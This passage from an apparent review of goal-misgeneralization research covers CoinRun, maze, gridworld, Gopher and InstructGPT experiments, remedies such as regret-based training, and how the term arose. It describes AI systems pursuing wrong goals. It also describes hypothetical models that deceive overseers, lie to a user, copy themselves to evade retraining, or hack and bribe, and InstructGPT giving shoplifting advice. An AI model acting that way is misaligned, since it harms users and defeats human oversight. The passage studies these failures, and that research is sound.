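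Mini and colleagues also looked for the cheese goal inside the network. About halfway through, the network represents the maze as 128 grids of 16 × 16 numbers, called channels. In 11 of them, the high numbers appeared wherever the cheese was. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the numbers in these channels with numbers recorded in a different maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

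In another test, the researchers set one of 32,768 numbers to a high value, at a position they chose in one of the channels. The mouse then often headed for the matching part of the maze and ignored the real cheese. Moving the actual cheese steered the mouse better than editing all 11 channels, so the network must contain other cheese-seeking parts they had not found.

Koch and colleagues had worried that trained systems might be mixtures of rules of thumb, in which case it would be unhelpful to ask what "the objective" is. This network is such a mixture, but researchers could find one component and use it to change the mouse's behavior. The details may not apply to the agent that trained with cheese in one fixed square, although the effect of distance was mostly consistent across more than a dozen agents with different training regions.

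### Color or shape

In the second maze experiment, position gave no clue to the goal. The 2021 agents were trained to reach a yellow gem, then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem, and they almost always chose the star. For the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues trained the agent with a yellow line and tested it with a yellow gem and a red line. Excluding cases where the red line lay on the only route to the gem, the agent went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102).

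The agent's preference for yellow is goal misgeneralization only if the designers wanted it to seek lines rather than yellow things. The reward never distinguished the two, so the preference reflects a tendency of the network or the training method.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, investigated that tendency by training over 1,000 agents. They first found a flaw in the original test. The software shrinks the game's picture from 512 × 512 pixels to 64 × 64 before the agent sees it, which made lines invisible about half the time but gems only about a fifth of the time. Some of the agents that seemed to prefer the gem may therefore not have been able to see the line. They built a smaller maze with objects that stayed visible, and the first agent they trained still preferred the yellow gem to the red line.

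They then trained 100 agents in the same way, changing only the random seed, which affected the network's starting parameters and the training levels. Most agents strongly preferred the gem to a red line, though several had no preference. When the researchers offered a green line instead, many chose it and others chose the gem. A general preference for color over shape can't explain why a green line attracted so many agents trained on a yellow one.

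Their explanation depends on how computers store color. A picture consists of three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue, and yellow is a combination of red and green:

| Object | Red | Green | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow line (training) | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Yellow gem | 255 | 255 | 0 |
| Red line | 255 | 0 | 0 |
| Green line | 0 | 255 | 0 |

An agent can learn to find the yellow line from the red grid, the green grid or both, and all three methods work equally well in training. An agent that relies on the green grid cannot detect a red line against a black background, so it goes to the yellow gem. If the line is green instead, the same agent sees two equally bright objects and can choose between them by shape. If this is right, agents that prefer a green line to a red one should also prefer the yellow gem to the red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek found this pattern, and the first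 preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second.

That leaves much unexplained. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it may have learned something about shape. In a separate batch of 512 agents trained on a white line, exactly one was both highly skilled and strongly inclined to choose a white gem over a yellow line. A developer who trained a single agent could not know whether it was typical. These results are also the clearest evidence in this group of experiments that underspecification plays a role, because agents with the same reward and training procedure ended up with different goals.

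### Keys and chests

The fourth experiment uses an idea from Matthew Barnett. The agent explores a maze containing keys and chests, each chest takes one key to open, and only opening chests earns reward. A training level might have 5 keys and 10 chests. Every key is then useful, and there are so many chests that the agent will come across them anyway, so an agent that mainly seeks keys does well. In a test level with 10 keys and 5 chests, half the keys are useless.

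In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests. Langosco and colleagues call collecting keys an instrumental goal, meaning that the agent learned to value something that was useful only for getting the reward.

This is the least clear of the four cases. Collecting extra keys barely reduces the agent's discounted reward, since at the discount the team used (γ = 0.999), a detour of 20 steps lowers the value of later rewards by only about 2%. One reader suggested that the agent's goal might be to collect all the keys and then open all the chests, which would make it more inefficient than misdirected. The better evidence for a wrong goal is that the agent sometimes spent the rest of the level trying to reach the keys it was already carrying, which the game displays in the top right corner of the screen, while a chest remained unopened.

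### Possible causes, and the limits of the evidence

Koch and colleagues suggested that the CoinRun agent learned to go right because that is a very simple rule for action, and they explained the mouse that went to the corner the same way. A reader objected that getting to the corner of a maze is much more complicated than always moving right. In the 2022 paper, Langosco and colleagues instead wrote about which *features* of a situation a network's inductive biases favor. They kept the idea that a proxy is easier to learn if it comes up more often than the reward. They also cited Singh and others, who found that agents with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the true reward when they train on a proxy.

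The team did not test these explanations separately, for example by training a CoinRun agent on levels where the coin was easier to detect than the end wall. They did vary how often training separated the two goals, and this had a large effect. Ramanauskas and Şimşek came closer to identifying a cause. The cause they found, a color channel, is more specific than "simplicity" and harder to guess in advance.

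Koch and colleagues said that their experiments show the failure exists but do not prove that it will occur in problems people care about. They chose each pair of goals, designed the training levels so that both would earn reward, and then chose a test in which the goals conflicted. The results therefore don't show how often the failure occurs when nobody is trying to produce it. They argued that it could be common, since almost every real-world task needs varied training and complex environments contain many proxies. Both premises are reasonable, but real training data may also sometimes separate a proxy from the intended objective, so the practical question is how much separation is enough to prevent the failure.

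### Training on the levels that matter

Abdel Sadek and colleagues investigated this question in simplified versions of the corner maze and keys and chests, and in a new maze where the mouse can go to a piece of cheese or to a dish that usually holds it. They varied the share of distinguishing levels, in which following the proxy can reduce the agent's reward. With standard training, the agents pursued the proxy in the corner maze and in keys and chests until distinguishing levels made up about 10% of training. In the cheese and dish maze, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked so well in CoinRun is therefore not enough in every game.

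The remedy they tested relies on regret, the difference between the best possible return in a level and the return the agent gets. For a policy π in level θ, it is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where V is the expected return and the maximum is over all policies π′. The delivery robot that seeks desks has a regret of 0 on an ordinary day and 1 on the day of the meeting. If 1% of training days are like the meeting day, its average regret is only 0.01, and training may stop there. But if an adversary (a second program) chooses the training days to make regret as high as possible, it will choose nothing but meeting days. The average regret rises to 1, and the robot has to learn to look for people.

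Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that this works in an ideal case. If training brings an agent's worst-case regret within a small amount ε of the minimum achievable, the agent's return in deployment will also be within ε of the best possible. The proof assumes that the adversary can choose any level the agent might later encounter and that the reward is correct in every such level.

In practice, an adversary has to find the high-regret levels and estimate their regret. One adversary in the experiments stores the highest-regret levels it has sampled and replays them, and a more advanced one also edits them to make similar levels. In the corner maze, every regret-based method produced the intended behavior when only 1% of levels were distinguishing. When the more advanced adversary could calculate the best possible return exactly, it succeeded in all three games at every nonzero share the researchers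 tried, down to 0.001%.

That calculation won't be possible for most real tasks. The practical alternative is to use the highest return the agent has achieved in the level, which underestimates regret if the agent has never done well there. In keys and chests, where agents rarely scored well by chance on levels with few chests, the advanced adversary with this estimate did worse than standard training. The adversaries also couldn't help if training contained no distinguishing levels, unless their edits could create some.

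### Help after training

If developers never find the distinguishing levels, the agent has to cope with them after training. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024), in *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, let a CoinRun agent that was uncertain ask for help from a second agent, which had trained with coins in random places. They tried five measures of uncertainty, all based on the probabilities the first agent gave to its actions, and all five improved the first agent's results.

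However, the agent mostly asked for help at the far right wall, after it had already passed the coin. Trinh and colleagues suggest that it may have realized there was no coin to be found. A simpler explanation is that in training the level ended when the agent touched the coin, so it had never stood at the wall with nothing left to do. The researchers also tried an anomaly detector, a program that scores how much a new situation differs from those in training. The detector and asking for help at random moments worked about equally well, and both did better than the five measures. Random requests probably helped because many came before the agent had passed the coin.

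To find out why the agent did not ask for help when it saw a misplaced coin, Trinh and colleagues trained two controllers on the test levels to decide when the helper should take over. One received the raw picture and called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other received only the agent's internal representation of the picture. It called for help less often when the coin was present (6.1%) than when it was absent (13.4%), mainly near ledges. Trinh and colleagues infer that the agent's internal state does not represent the coin at all.

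This is suggestive, but a controller can do well without using everything in its input. The conclusion also fits poorly with Langosco and colleagues' results, in which the agent failed less often than one that couldn't see the coin. The two teams trained different agents, and information about the coin could affect some actions without being easy to use. Training a simple classifier to read the coin's position from the agent's internal state would be a more direct test.

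Armstrong and colleagues avoided the problem by applying ACE, a proprietary algorithm, to the pictures the agent saw. ACE first recorded pictures from 50 levels with randomly placed coins, without any reward. It then compared these with the rewarded and unrewarded pictures from training and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the right-hand end and one for getting the coin. A person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training on the chosen function, the agent collected the coin in 71.70% of the test levels, up from 59.13%. An agent that pursued the average of the two functions, which required no human choice, collected it in 65.42%.

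Armstrong and colleagues present this as a solution to the CoinRun problem, and in one level their agent turns back for a coin that the standard agent leaves behind. But their agent still missed the coin in 28% of levels. They do not report how often an agent with the correct reward in those levels would collect the coin, so we can't tell how many of the misses come from a wrong goal and how many from monsters and lava.

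## DeepMind's 2022 paper: correct reward, wrong goal

The simplest example in the paper by Shah and colleagues is an assistant that learns to book flights for a user, Alice, from her past flight choices. It involves no game or neural network, whereas all the agents in the 2021 experiments learned to play games by reinforcement learning.

### Two settings that fit the same choices

The assistant scores each flight by multiplying its cost, its number of stops and a night-flight value (1 for yes, 0 for no) by separate weights and adding the results. It then books the highest-scoring flight. It learns by searching for three weights that would have reproduced Alice's past choices. Alice's own weights are −1 for cost, −5 for stops and −3 for night flights, so she dislikes all three. The table shows the two past choices from the paper, followed by an invented later one.

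| Flight | Cost | Stops | Night | Score with weights −1, −5, −3 | Score with weights 1, −5, 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice: Alice took | 7 | 0 | 1 | −10 | 9 |
| Alice rejected | 4 | 1 | 1 | −12 | 1 |
| Alice rejected | 8 | 1 | 0 | −13 | 3 |
| Second choice: Alice took | 8 | 0 | 1 | −11 | 10 |
| Alice rejected | 5 | 1 | 1 | −13 | 2 |
| Alice rejected | 7 | 1 | 0 | −12 | 2 |
| Later: cheap day flight | 3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | 3 |
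| Later: expensive night flight | 9 | 0 | 1 | −12 | 11 |

Both sets of weights match every choice Alice made. She always took the nonstop flight, so a strong dislike of stops explains her choices whether or not she minds paying more or flying at night. With the second set, the assistant acts as if she likes paying more and flying at night, so when it later chooses between two nonstop flights, it books the one she would hate.

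In a neural network, the parameters take the place of the three weights, and inductive biases and chance decide which of the well-scoring settings training finds. This argument covers every kind of bad generalization, including an agent that just flails. Shah and colleagues therefore set three requirements for their examples:

- **Misgeneralization.** The system behaves well in training but badly in the new setting, before any further training.
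- **Robust capabilities.** It has clear capabilities that it visibly keeps in the new setting.
- **Attributable goal.** There is some non-trivial task on which its behavior in the new setting is nearly optimal.

The word "non-trivial" rules out the all-purpose reward, discussed in the 2021 dispute, that makes anything an agent does optimal. The paper's formal definition also requires the system to still be capable of doing what its designers wanted.

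### Shields and apples

Monster Gridworld is a 14 × 14 board that starts with five apples, five shields and five monsters. The agent gains 1 point for each apple it collects and loses 1 point each time a monster catches it without a shield. If the agent is carrying a shield, it loses no points, and the monster and the shield both disappear. Shields earn no points and are useful only against monsters, so the best policy is to concentrate on shields while there are monsters and on apples afterwards.

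Shah and colleagues trained one agent on episodes of 25 steps, during which monsters are almost always present, and tested it on episodes of 200 steps. After 25 steps, trained agents have often destroyed all the monsters, but this agent kept collecting shields and ended up with fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the 200-step agent. Once the monsters were gone, both picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

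The researchers kept the same board and rules for the test and only let the agent run for longer. The agent created the unfamiliar situation itself by destroying the monsters.

The agent's goal is harder to identify. Shah and his coauthors place it in the middle of a spectrum from always preferring shields to preferring them only when there are monsters. This makes it a weak case by their third requirement, since an agent that only somewhat overvalues shields may not be nearly optimal at any simple task. The forum post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* lists other goals that might do about equally well in training, such as collecting exactly five shields and then apples. Its two contributors suspected that networks tend to learn whichever goal takes the fewest parameters to encode, but they did not test this. A commenter thought the order in which a network learns things might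 matter more.

### A forest without a test phase

In Tree Gridworld, the agent gets 1 point for each tree it chops on a board with room for ten. New trees grow faster when more are standing. With n trees left, the chance that a new one appears is

r(n) = max(0.000001, 0.3 × log(1 + n) / log 11).

This gives about 0.29 with nine trees, 0.09 with one, and one in a million with none. Chopping the last tree therefore almost completely ends the supply.

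The agent learns as it acts, and nobody resets the board. At first it moves at random and rarely chops anything. Its reward rises as it improves, but it soon starts chopping even when only one to three trees are left. Most boards then lose all their trees, and the reward stays near zero for a long time. Eventually the agent learns to spare the last few trees, and by the end it mostly leaves trees alone when six or fewer are standing and chops much more readily when seven or more are. In other runs, the researchers set the minimum growth rate to zero, and the agent never recovered.

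To fit this into their framework, Shah and colleagues treat everything the agent has experienced so far as its training and the present moment as the test. Until the reward peaked, getting better at chopping had always raised it, so the agent's experience was consistent with both "chop sustainably" and "chop as fast as possible". The example shows that a system that never stops learning may still not correct its own mistakes, because it may do something irreversible first. In a forum post accompanying the paper, the team described a more extreme possibility, in which an AI system copies itself to a server where it can't be trained further.

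However, ignorance may explain the agent's behavior better than a wrong goal does. The agent had little or no experience of running out of trees, so it may not have learned that they would run out. That would explain its behavior at least as well as a goal of chopping as fast as possible.

The evidence that the pattern recurs is also weaker than it may look. *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* treats the 256 boards the agent played at once as 256 repetitions, but all the boards trained a single policy. Shah's team does report seeing the same pattern in runs with other seeds.

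### "What's 6?"

The third example uses Gopher, a DeepMind language model with 280 billion parameters, and involves no reinforcement learning. The researchers prompted it with ten worked examples in which a computer evaluates an expression with exactly two unknowns, such as x + y − 3, by asking for the value of each unknown and then giving the answer. The prompt takes the place of training here, although it doesn't change the model's parameters.

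They then tested Gopher on expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 randomly generated prompts for each number. It generalized correctly to one unknown and to three. When there were none, it asked a pointless question before answering, even though the prompt explicitly told it to give the value once it knew all the variables. Given 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" and answered 8 after the user replied that 6 was 6.

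Gopher asked one question when there was one unknown and three when there were three, so it can't simply have been copying the format of two questions and an answer. It could evidently keep track of which values it still needed, which supports the paper's description of its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering. Its arithmetic was less reliable, and in one transcript it evaluated 6 + u as −4 when u was −4.

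### The agent that followed a bad guide

DeepMind's Cultural General Intelligence Team, not Shah's team, built the agent that followed its partner through colored spheres in the wrong order. The team had trained it for *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* (2022), a project on agents that learn by watching others.

Each episode has a secret, randomly chosen order in which the agent should visit the spheres. The first sphere always earns 1 point. After that, a correct sphere earns 1 and an incorrect one loses 1. The agent can follow the order in either direction, so with five spheres the chance of guessing it is 2/4!, or 1 in 12. In training, an expert bot that knew the order accompanied the agent for part of the time, and the agent learned to follow the bot and to remember the route after it disappeared. The agent got no reward for following, but its network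 also had to predict the bot's position as a separate task, which encouraged it to keep track of the bot.

For the test, Shah and colleagues substituted an "anti-expert" that always goes to an incorrect sphere next and never disappears. The agent followed it and lost points, even though its inputs include the rewards it has just received, which gave it enough information to notice the problem. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, which is a capability generalization failure.

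The original team had similarly seen their agent keep following a bot that switched to an incorrect route halfway through an episode. If the bot showed the agent an incorrect route and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that route from memory. "Imitate the demonstration" therefore describes its goal better than "follow the partner".

*Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* also contains evidence about why the agent never learned to find the order for itself. In a small, flat world with four spheres, an agent with the same reward first learned to follow the bot, then to remember the route, and finally to work out the order by trial and error without needing the bot. The final agent trained on a schedule that made its tasks harder when the bot was helping it a lot and easier when the bot was helping it too little. With a simpler version of this schedule,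 which adjusted only the size of the world, the agent never learned to work out the order on its own.

The reward was correct, but other parts of the training encouraged imitation, which the team wanted to study. Shah's team calls this example "in the wild" because nobody had designed it to show goal misgeneralization. It is weaker evidence of how often the failure arises in training that doesn't favor the proxy.

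### Advice for shoplifters

The fifth example is InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI fine-tuned on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues speculate that its fine-tuning included few harmful questions. If so, the goal of giving informative answers to all questions would have done as well in training as the intended goal of giving them only to harmless questions.

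Shah's team calls this only a "possible example" because the reward may not have been correct. According to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI had labelers put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when labeling the training data, but reversed these priorities for the final evaluations. If the labelers would have preferred the shoplifting advice to a refusal, the model did what its training rewarded, and the failure would be specification gaming. One of InstructGPT's authors told Shah's team that the rewards for such answers were probably noisy, with some labelers preferring the harmful answer and others not.

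In their forum post, the team suggested asking how the labelers would have reacted if the model had politely declined. If they would have preferred a refusal, the failure is goal misgeneralization. But when labelers disagree, the question may have no single answer, and the team expected such cases to become harder to classify as systems grow more complicated. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both failures can occur at once, if designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly. The distinction matters because new instructions for labelers would correct a flawed reward, while a model that had learned the wrong goal from correct rewards would need to see more harmful questions in training.

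### CoinRun again, and older cases

Shah and colleagues also repeated the CoinRun experiment with a different training algorithm, a network with memory, and about 100 million levels available for training instead of 100,000. Agents trained with the coin at the end of the level again ran to the end and typically ignored a coin placed in the middle. They earned almost the same reward when the coin was invisible, which suggests that they collected coins only by accident. This result is cleaner than that of Langosco and colleagues, whose agent missed the coin less often than an agent that could not see it.

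The researchers then trained agents with the coin placed at random within the last 20% of the level. In the test, these agents collected coins anywhere in the level, although they had never trained with one in the first 80%. Shah and colleagues show hand-picked videos of both kinds of agent on the project's website. They describe the same behavior in the randomly selected runs on a second page, *coinrun videos*.

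The paper also reinterprets four earlier studies of image classifiers as goal misgeneralization:

- A skin-lesion classifier was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the picture contained a ruler.
- A pneumonia detector responded to which hospital had taken the X-ray.
- A system meant to recognize criminals from their faces may have been telling smiles from frowns. Shah's team says it does not endorse such research.
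- A classifier for wolves and huskies, whose makers had deliberately chosen only wolf pictures with snow in them, answered "wolf" whenever it saw snow.

These cases stretch the word "goal", since a classifier only outputs a label. Some may also not come from ambiguous training data. The hospitals in the pneumonia study differed in how ill their patients were, so knowing the hospital could have improved the classifier's guesses in training. If so, training favored the proxy, the more familiar problem that D'Amour and colleagues distinguished from underspecification.

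### How hard the examples were to find

In the forum thread *How hard was it to find the examples of goal misgeneralization?*, a reader asked whether the results had taken much "coaxing". Shah replied from memory and warned that he might have some details wrong. He said that the sphere-visiting agent and InstructGPT had needed no coaxing, and that the idea behind the Gopher example had worked immediately.

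The gridworlds took more effort. The researchers knew from the start what they wanted Monster Gridworld to show, but their first agents ran away from the monsters and ignored the shields. The researchers made the monsters faster in response. Other agents never learned to plan their routes well. Tree Gridworld began as a version of the same game without episodes, but the researchers couldn't find an algorithm that learned to collect shields in it, so they eventually removed the shields and kept a simpler game.

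Many other attempts didn't make it into the paper. For example, the team suspected that a language model that had summarized news articles would learn to state facts about the world, and would invent them when summarizing essays that contained none. The model did sometimes invent facts, but Shah's overall impression was that it was behaving strangely rather than competently pursuing a wrong goal.

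A commenter in the thread concluded that this competent kind of misgeneralization "isn't the default in most situations". That seems a fair reading of Shah's account, but the account covers only a few attempts by people looking for the failure. In the paper, Shah and colleagues acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to show goal misgeneralization, and that such examples are little evidence of how likely it is. They suggest listing features that never change in training, varying them in tests, and counting how many cause the failure. They would also like to know how the result changes with scale.

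In their blog post, Shah and colleagues invited researchers to submit examples of goal misgeneralization to a public spreadsheet. The examples could show how varied the failure is but not how often it occurs, because the spreadsheet leaves out systems that generalized well.

### From small failures to catastrophe

The paper's argument about catastrophic risk starts with two hypothetical systems, both very knowledgeable and intelligent. The intended model does what its designers want, while the deceptive model has some other goal and knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. Both behave identically in training, so they get the same score even when the scoring is correct. If training produces the deceptive model, that model will look for ways to get around human oversight.

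This argument shows that a deceptive model could get good scores, but not that training is likely to produce one. Shah and colleagues say their framework does not predict which goal a system will learn.

Their experiments don't support this step much either. The sphere-visiting agent did well in training because its partner was always right, and it didn't need to know what its designers wanted. The deceptive model would do well because it understood what would happen to it otherwise, so its goal would not have to resemble the intended one. None of the five examples shows this understanding or an attempt to hide anything.

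The difference also affects prevention. More varied training worked in Monster Gridworld and CoinRun because it included situations where pursuing the wrong goal earned less reward. A deceptive model would behave well in any situation it took to be part of training, so variety alone might never expose it.

A second story involves a less exotic AI system, which learns to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic. She usually meets her friends in restaurants, so the system learns to book restaurants instead of arranging whatever she prefers. During the pandemic, she asks for a video call. The system offers her a restaurant table anyway, mentions a curry she has been missing, and falsely tells her that vaccinated people can't catch the virus.

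The experiments support the first half of this story, because the sphere-visiting agent also kept to its habit even though it had information that the habit had stopped working. The experiments don't support the part about the lie. To lie like this, a system would have to treat Alice's objection as an obstacle and choose a false statement because it would change her mind.

Shah and colleagues draw a more general concern from the scheduler example. Many features of the world stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a major world war, and a learned goal may depend on any of them. If one changes, a few AI systems might fail, and their failures might change the world further and cause other systems to fail.

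Their most extreme story is about a system that writes software. It has learned to get people to click the button that accepts its code, and it eventually hacks into financial systems to pay for bribes. They consider the story quite implausible as written but know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* later treated reward tampering, in which a system interferes with the process that supplies its reward, as a possible kind of goal misgeneralization.

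### Remedies and their difficulties

Shah and colleagues recommend first making sure the scoring function is good, and monitoring the system after deployment. Monitoring may reveal a wrong goal, but developers would still have to work out how to retrain the system. The researchers suggest five approaches and concede that no combination of current techniques is a complete solution.

| Approach | How it would help | Difficulty |
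|---|---|---|
| More diverse training data | Training includes situations in which the wrong goal scores badly | Developers must anticipate every relevant kind of variety |
| Maintaining uncertainty | The system keeps many functions that fit the training data and asks people when they disagree | It takes a lot of computation. Requiring unanimity may make the system too cautious, and averaging makes it depend heavily on its starting assumptions |
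| Understanding inductive biases | Researchers predict which goal training will favor and adjust the method | It needs a better understanding of how networks generalize |
| Interpretability | Researchers examine a model's internal computation and select models that do the right thing for good reasons | Training may produce a model that deceives the interpretability tools too |
| Recursive evaluation | Other models help people evaluate the system, for example by pointing out flaws in a debate | Ideally the other models would know whatever the system knows about its own bad behavior, but this may not hold |

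Experiments by Abdel Sadek and colleagues showed that even the right kind of variety may be too rare in training to help. Shah's team also mentions larger models and more computing power as general aids to robustness, but Ngo and colleagues warned that greater competence can also help a model pursue a wrong goal.

The flight-booking assistant could maintain uncertainty by keeping both sets of weights. It would then find that they lead to different choices between the two nonstop flights, and it could ask Alice. But a large share of all possible weights fit her two past choices, so an assistant that acted only when all of those weights led to the same choice would ask her about a great many bookings.

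Interpretability and recursive evaluation are meant mainly to address deception. Shah and colleagues offer them in response to an objection based on the no-free-lunch theorem, which roughly means that no learning method does well on every possible problem, so nobody can guarantee complete robustness. They expect the worst failures to come from models that actively trick people. Such a model must in some sense know that its actions are not what people want, and researchers can look for that knowledge and penalize the deception. This approach helps less with a system like the sphere-visiting agent, which may contain no such knowledge.

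## How one name replaced the other

Langosco and colleagues put the name "goal misgeneralization" in the title of their revised preprint in June 2022, more than three months before DeepMind's paper came out in October. But they credit Rohin Shah of DeepMind with proposing the name.

### Two titles for one preprint

Versions 1 and 2 of the preprint have the old title, and version 3 has the new one.

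| Date | Publication | Name for the failure | Authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2021 | Preprint, version 1 | Objective robustness failure | Koch, Langosco, Pfau, Le, Sharkey |
| 2021 | Listing on the ICML website | Objective robustness failure | Langosco, Sharkey |
| 23 June 2022 | Preprint, version 3 | Goal misgeneralization | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Orseau, Krueger |
| July 2022 | ICML proceedings | Goal misgeneralization | Langosco, Koch, Sharkey, Pfau, Krueger |
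| 4 October 2022 | DeepMind paper, version 1 | Goal misgeneralization | Shah, Varma, Kumar, Phuong, Krakovna, Uesato, Kenton |

The preprint posted in May 2021 got the title *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* only in a later version. The preprint server shows the newest version by default but files every version under one number, which begins with the year and month of the first. Anyone who takes the title from the page and the date from the number will date the name a year too early.

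Readers of version 3 would also have had trouble learning that the name was Shah's. In the first footnote, Langosco and colleagues mention only that a previous version used "objective robustness failure". They thank Shah for guidance and feedback but never mention DeepMind's paper in the body of the text. They list it as "Forthcoming" in their references, so they knew of it before it was public.

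### What the new words changed

The description of the failure hardly changed. In the abstract on the 2021 ICML listing, Langosco and Sharkey wrote that it occurs when an agent "retains its capabilities out-of-distribution yet pursues the wrong objective". In the ICML abstract, Langosco and colleagues kept this wording but replaced "objective" with "goal". They still called the failure a type of robustness failure, as Shah and colleagues did in their abstract a few months later.

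Designers want "objective robustness" but want to avoid "goal misgeneralization", so swapping the terms can easily cause confusion. In version 3, Langosco and colleagues write that methods for finding relationships that hold across all of a system's training environments might help a model learn what really causes its reward "and increase goal misgeneralization". They must mean the opposite. The sentence would make sense with "objective robustness" in it, so somebody most likely replaced the old term without changing the verb.

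The old terms also remain elsewhere in the paper. One appendix labels two kinds of simulated behavior "OR Failure" and "CR Failure" (for objective robustness and capability robustness), and another refers to "objective non-robustness". The main text keeps the terms "intended objective" and "behavioral objective", so the "goal" in the paper's title is the "behavioral objective" in its definition.

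"Objective" was a confusing word for this failure because researchers also use it for the quantity that training maximizes. "Objective robustness" could therefore sound like a property of the reward function, even though the reward function is correct in these experiments. "Goal" avoids that reading but has its own technical meaning. In the standard mathematical description of a reinforcement learning task, a goal state is a situation the agent is supposed to reach, such as the maze square with the cheese. Langosco and colleagues explain in their footnote that they mean goal-directed behavior more broadly. But they also use the narrower sense when they describe an agent that goes to "the location where the goal was during training". There, "goal" means a square on a grid rather than the agent's tendency to go to it, which is what misgeneralizes.

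The new term was also easier to use because it has a corresponding verb, which the old term lacks. Langosco and colleagues could write that "the critic misgeneralizes", or compare an agent with a "fully misgeneralizing" one that ignores the coin. Machine learning researchers already used "generalization" for performance on new data. In 2021, Koch and his coauthors had said they wanted standard terms partly to help people worried about AI risk talk to the wider field, which already knew about ordinary robustness failures.

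The name also combines the two framings from the 2021 dispute. "Misgeneralization" fits Shah's preference for asking how a system will behave in new situations, while "goal" keeps the starting question of Hubinger's scheme, which is what the system is trying to achieve. This may have helped both sides accept the name, though that is a guess. The name did not answer the argument that the two kinds of robustness reduce to one, because using it still requires deciding when a system has a goal.

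Langosco and colleagues were more confident on that point in the revised paper than they had been a year earlier. In 2021 they described a spectrum from failures of capability to failures of objective, with no clean boundary. In version 3 they call goal misgeneralization "a natural category" because it has distinct causes and poses distinct problems. They compare it to networks' failures on adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model go wrong.

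They have a good case that the problems are distinct, since a competent agent can do harm that an incompetent one can't. Their claim about causes is weaker. They say that several solutions fit the training data and the system's inductive biases favor one of them. But this also explains why an agent that memorizes a route through a maze wanders at random when it starts somewhere else, which they class as a capability generalization failure. They can reply that varied training stops an agent from memorizing routes but doesn't stop it from learning a proxy. That difference is real, but it concerns which kind of variety the training lacked, so it fits a spectrum at least as well as a sharp division.

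### Why not use an existing term?

Researchers already had several terms for models that rely on the wrong clue, including "shortcut learning" and "spurious correlation". Langosco and colleagues accept that these problems resemble their own and call what they share "competent misgeneralization". But they argue that earlier work on how systems behave in new situations had mostly failed to distinguish a system that stops working from one that capably does the wrong thing.

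They thought reinforcement learning was the best setting for making that distinction. In supervised learning, where a model learns from labeled examples, it is hard to tell whether a model that gives a wrong label lacks skill or has the wrong aim. They mention the debate over whether adversarial examples are flaws in a model or evidence that it uses real patterns people don't notice. The distinction is easier to make for an agent that acts in an environment, because its capabilities correspond roughly to understanding how the environment works, and its goal to a reward function.

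In October, Shah and colleagues dropped this restriction and defined the failure for learning algorithms in general, so the name covered more systems than it had in June. The broader definition included language models, but it also brought back the difficulty with classifiers.

Another candidate was "unidentifiability", from inverse reinforcement learning. Langosco and colleagues borrow Amin and Singh's 2016 distinction between two reasons an observer may be unable to work out an agent's reward function from its behavior. One, which Amin and Singh call representational unidentifiability, is that different reward functions can lead to the same best behavior in every environment. For example, doubling all the delivery robot's rewards, from 1 per parcel to 2, would not change its best behavior, so no experiment could distinguish the two reward functions.

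The other reason, experimental unidentifiability, is that the observer hasn't seen a situation, such as the department meeting, in which the candidate rewards call for different behavior. Goal misgeneralization can occur when an agent meets such a situation only after training. The analogy explains how the ambiguity arises, but "unidentifiability" would be a poor name for the failure. It describes ambiguity in the evidence, and an agent trained on ambiguous evidence may still happen to learn the intended goal.

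People worried about AI risk had older terms for related concerns. Langosco and colleagues trace public discussion of these concerns back to at least 2016, when Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, published a page on "optimization daemons". They also list the terms "subsystem reasoning", "inner optimizers" and "inner alignment". These discussions mostly concerned mesa-optimizers, so any of these terms could have caused the confusion that the team had tried to avoid in 2021.

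### How independent were the two groups?

Langosco and colleagues report in their statement of contributions that two members of their team, Koch and Langosco, "independently" proposed demonstrating the failure. This is evidence that the idea was circulating by 2021, at least among people who had read the same forum posts, but not that the Langosco team and DeepMind arrived at the concept separately.

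Langosco and colleagues, the first team to demonstrate the concept, thank Shah and Hubinger, who had both helped shape it, for guidance and feedback "throughout the course of this project". Shah then led the DeepMind paper, which builds on the earlier one and repeats its CoinRun experiment.

DeepMind's influence on the revised paper went beyond Shah's advice. Version 3 adds a formal definition based on work that Laurent Orseau published with McGill and Legg in 2018 on how to tell whether a system's behavior looks more like that of a goal-directed agent or a device. Langosco and Krueger planned the experiment that tests this definition, and Orseau, who worked at DeepMind, ran it. He joined after ICML's deadline for adding authors, so the preprint lists him but the proceedings don't.

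Krueger had also coauthored *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, the 2018 paper that introduced the term "reward-result gap". The revised paper criticizes Krueger and his 2018 coauthors for not noting that some agents may not appear to be optimizing anything.

Shah's team trained its own gridworld agents, prompted a language model and used a different training algorithm for CoinRun, so an error in the Langosco team's code could not have produced the Shah team's results. It is therefore reasonable to count the two papers as separate evidence that the failure can occur, but not as separate discoveries of the concept, because the people who developed it were in contact before either paper used the new name.

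### Who the "Cambridge" authors were

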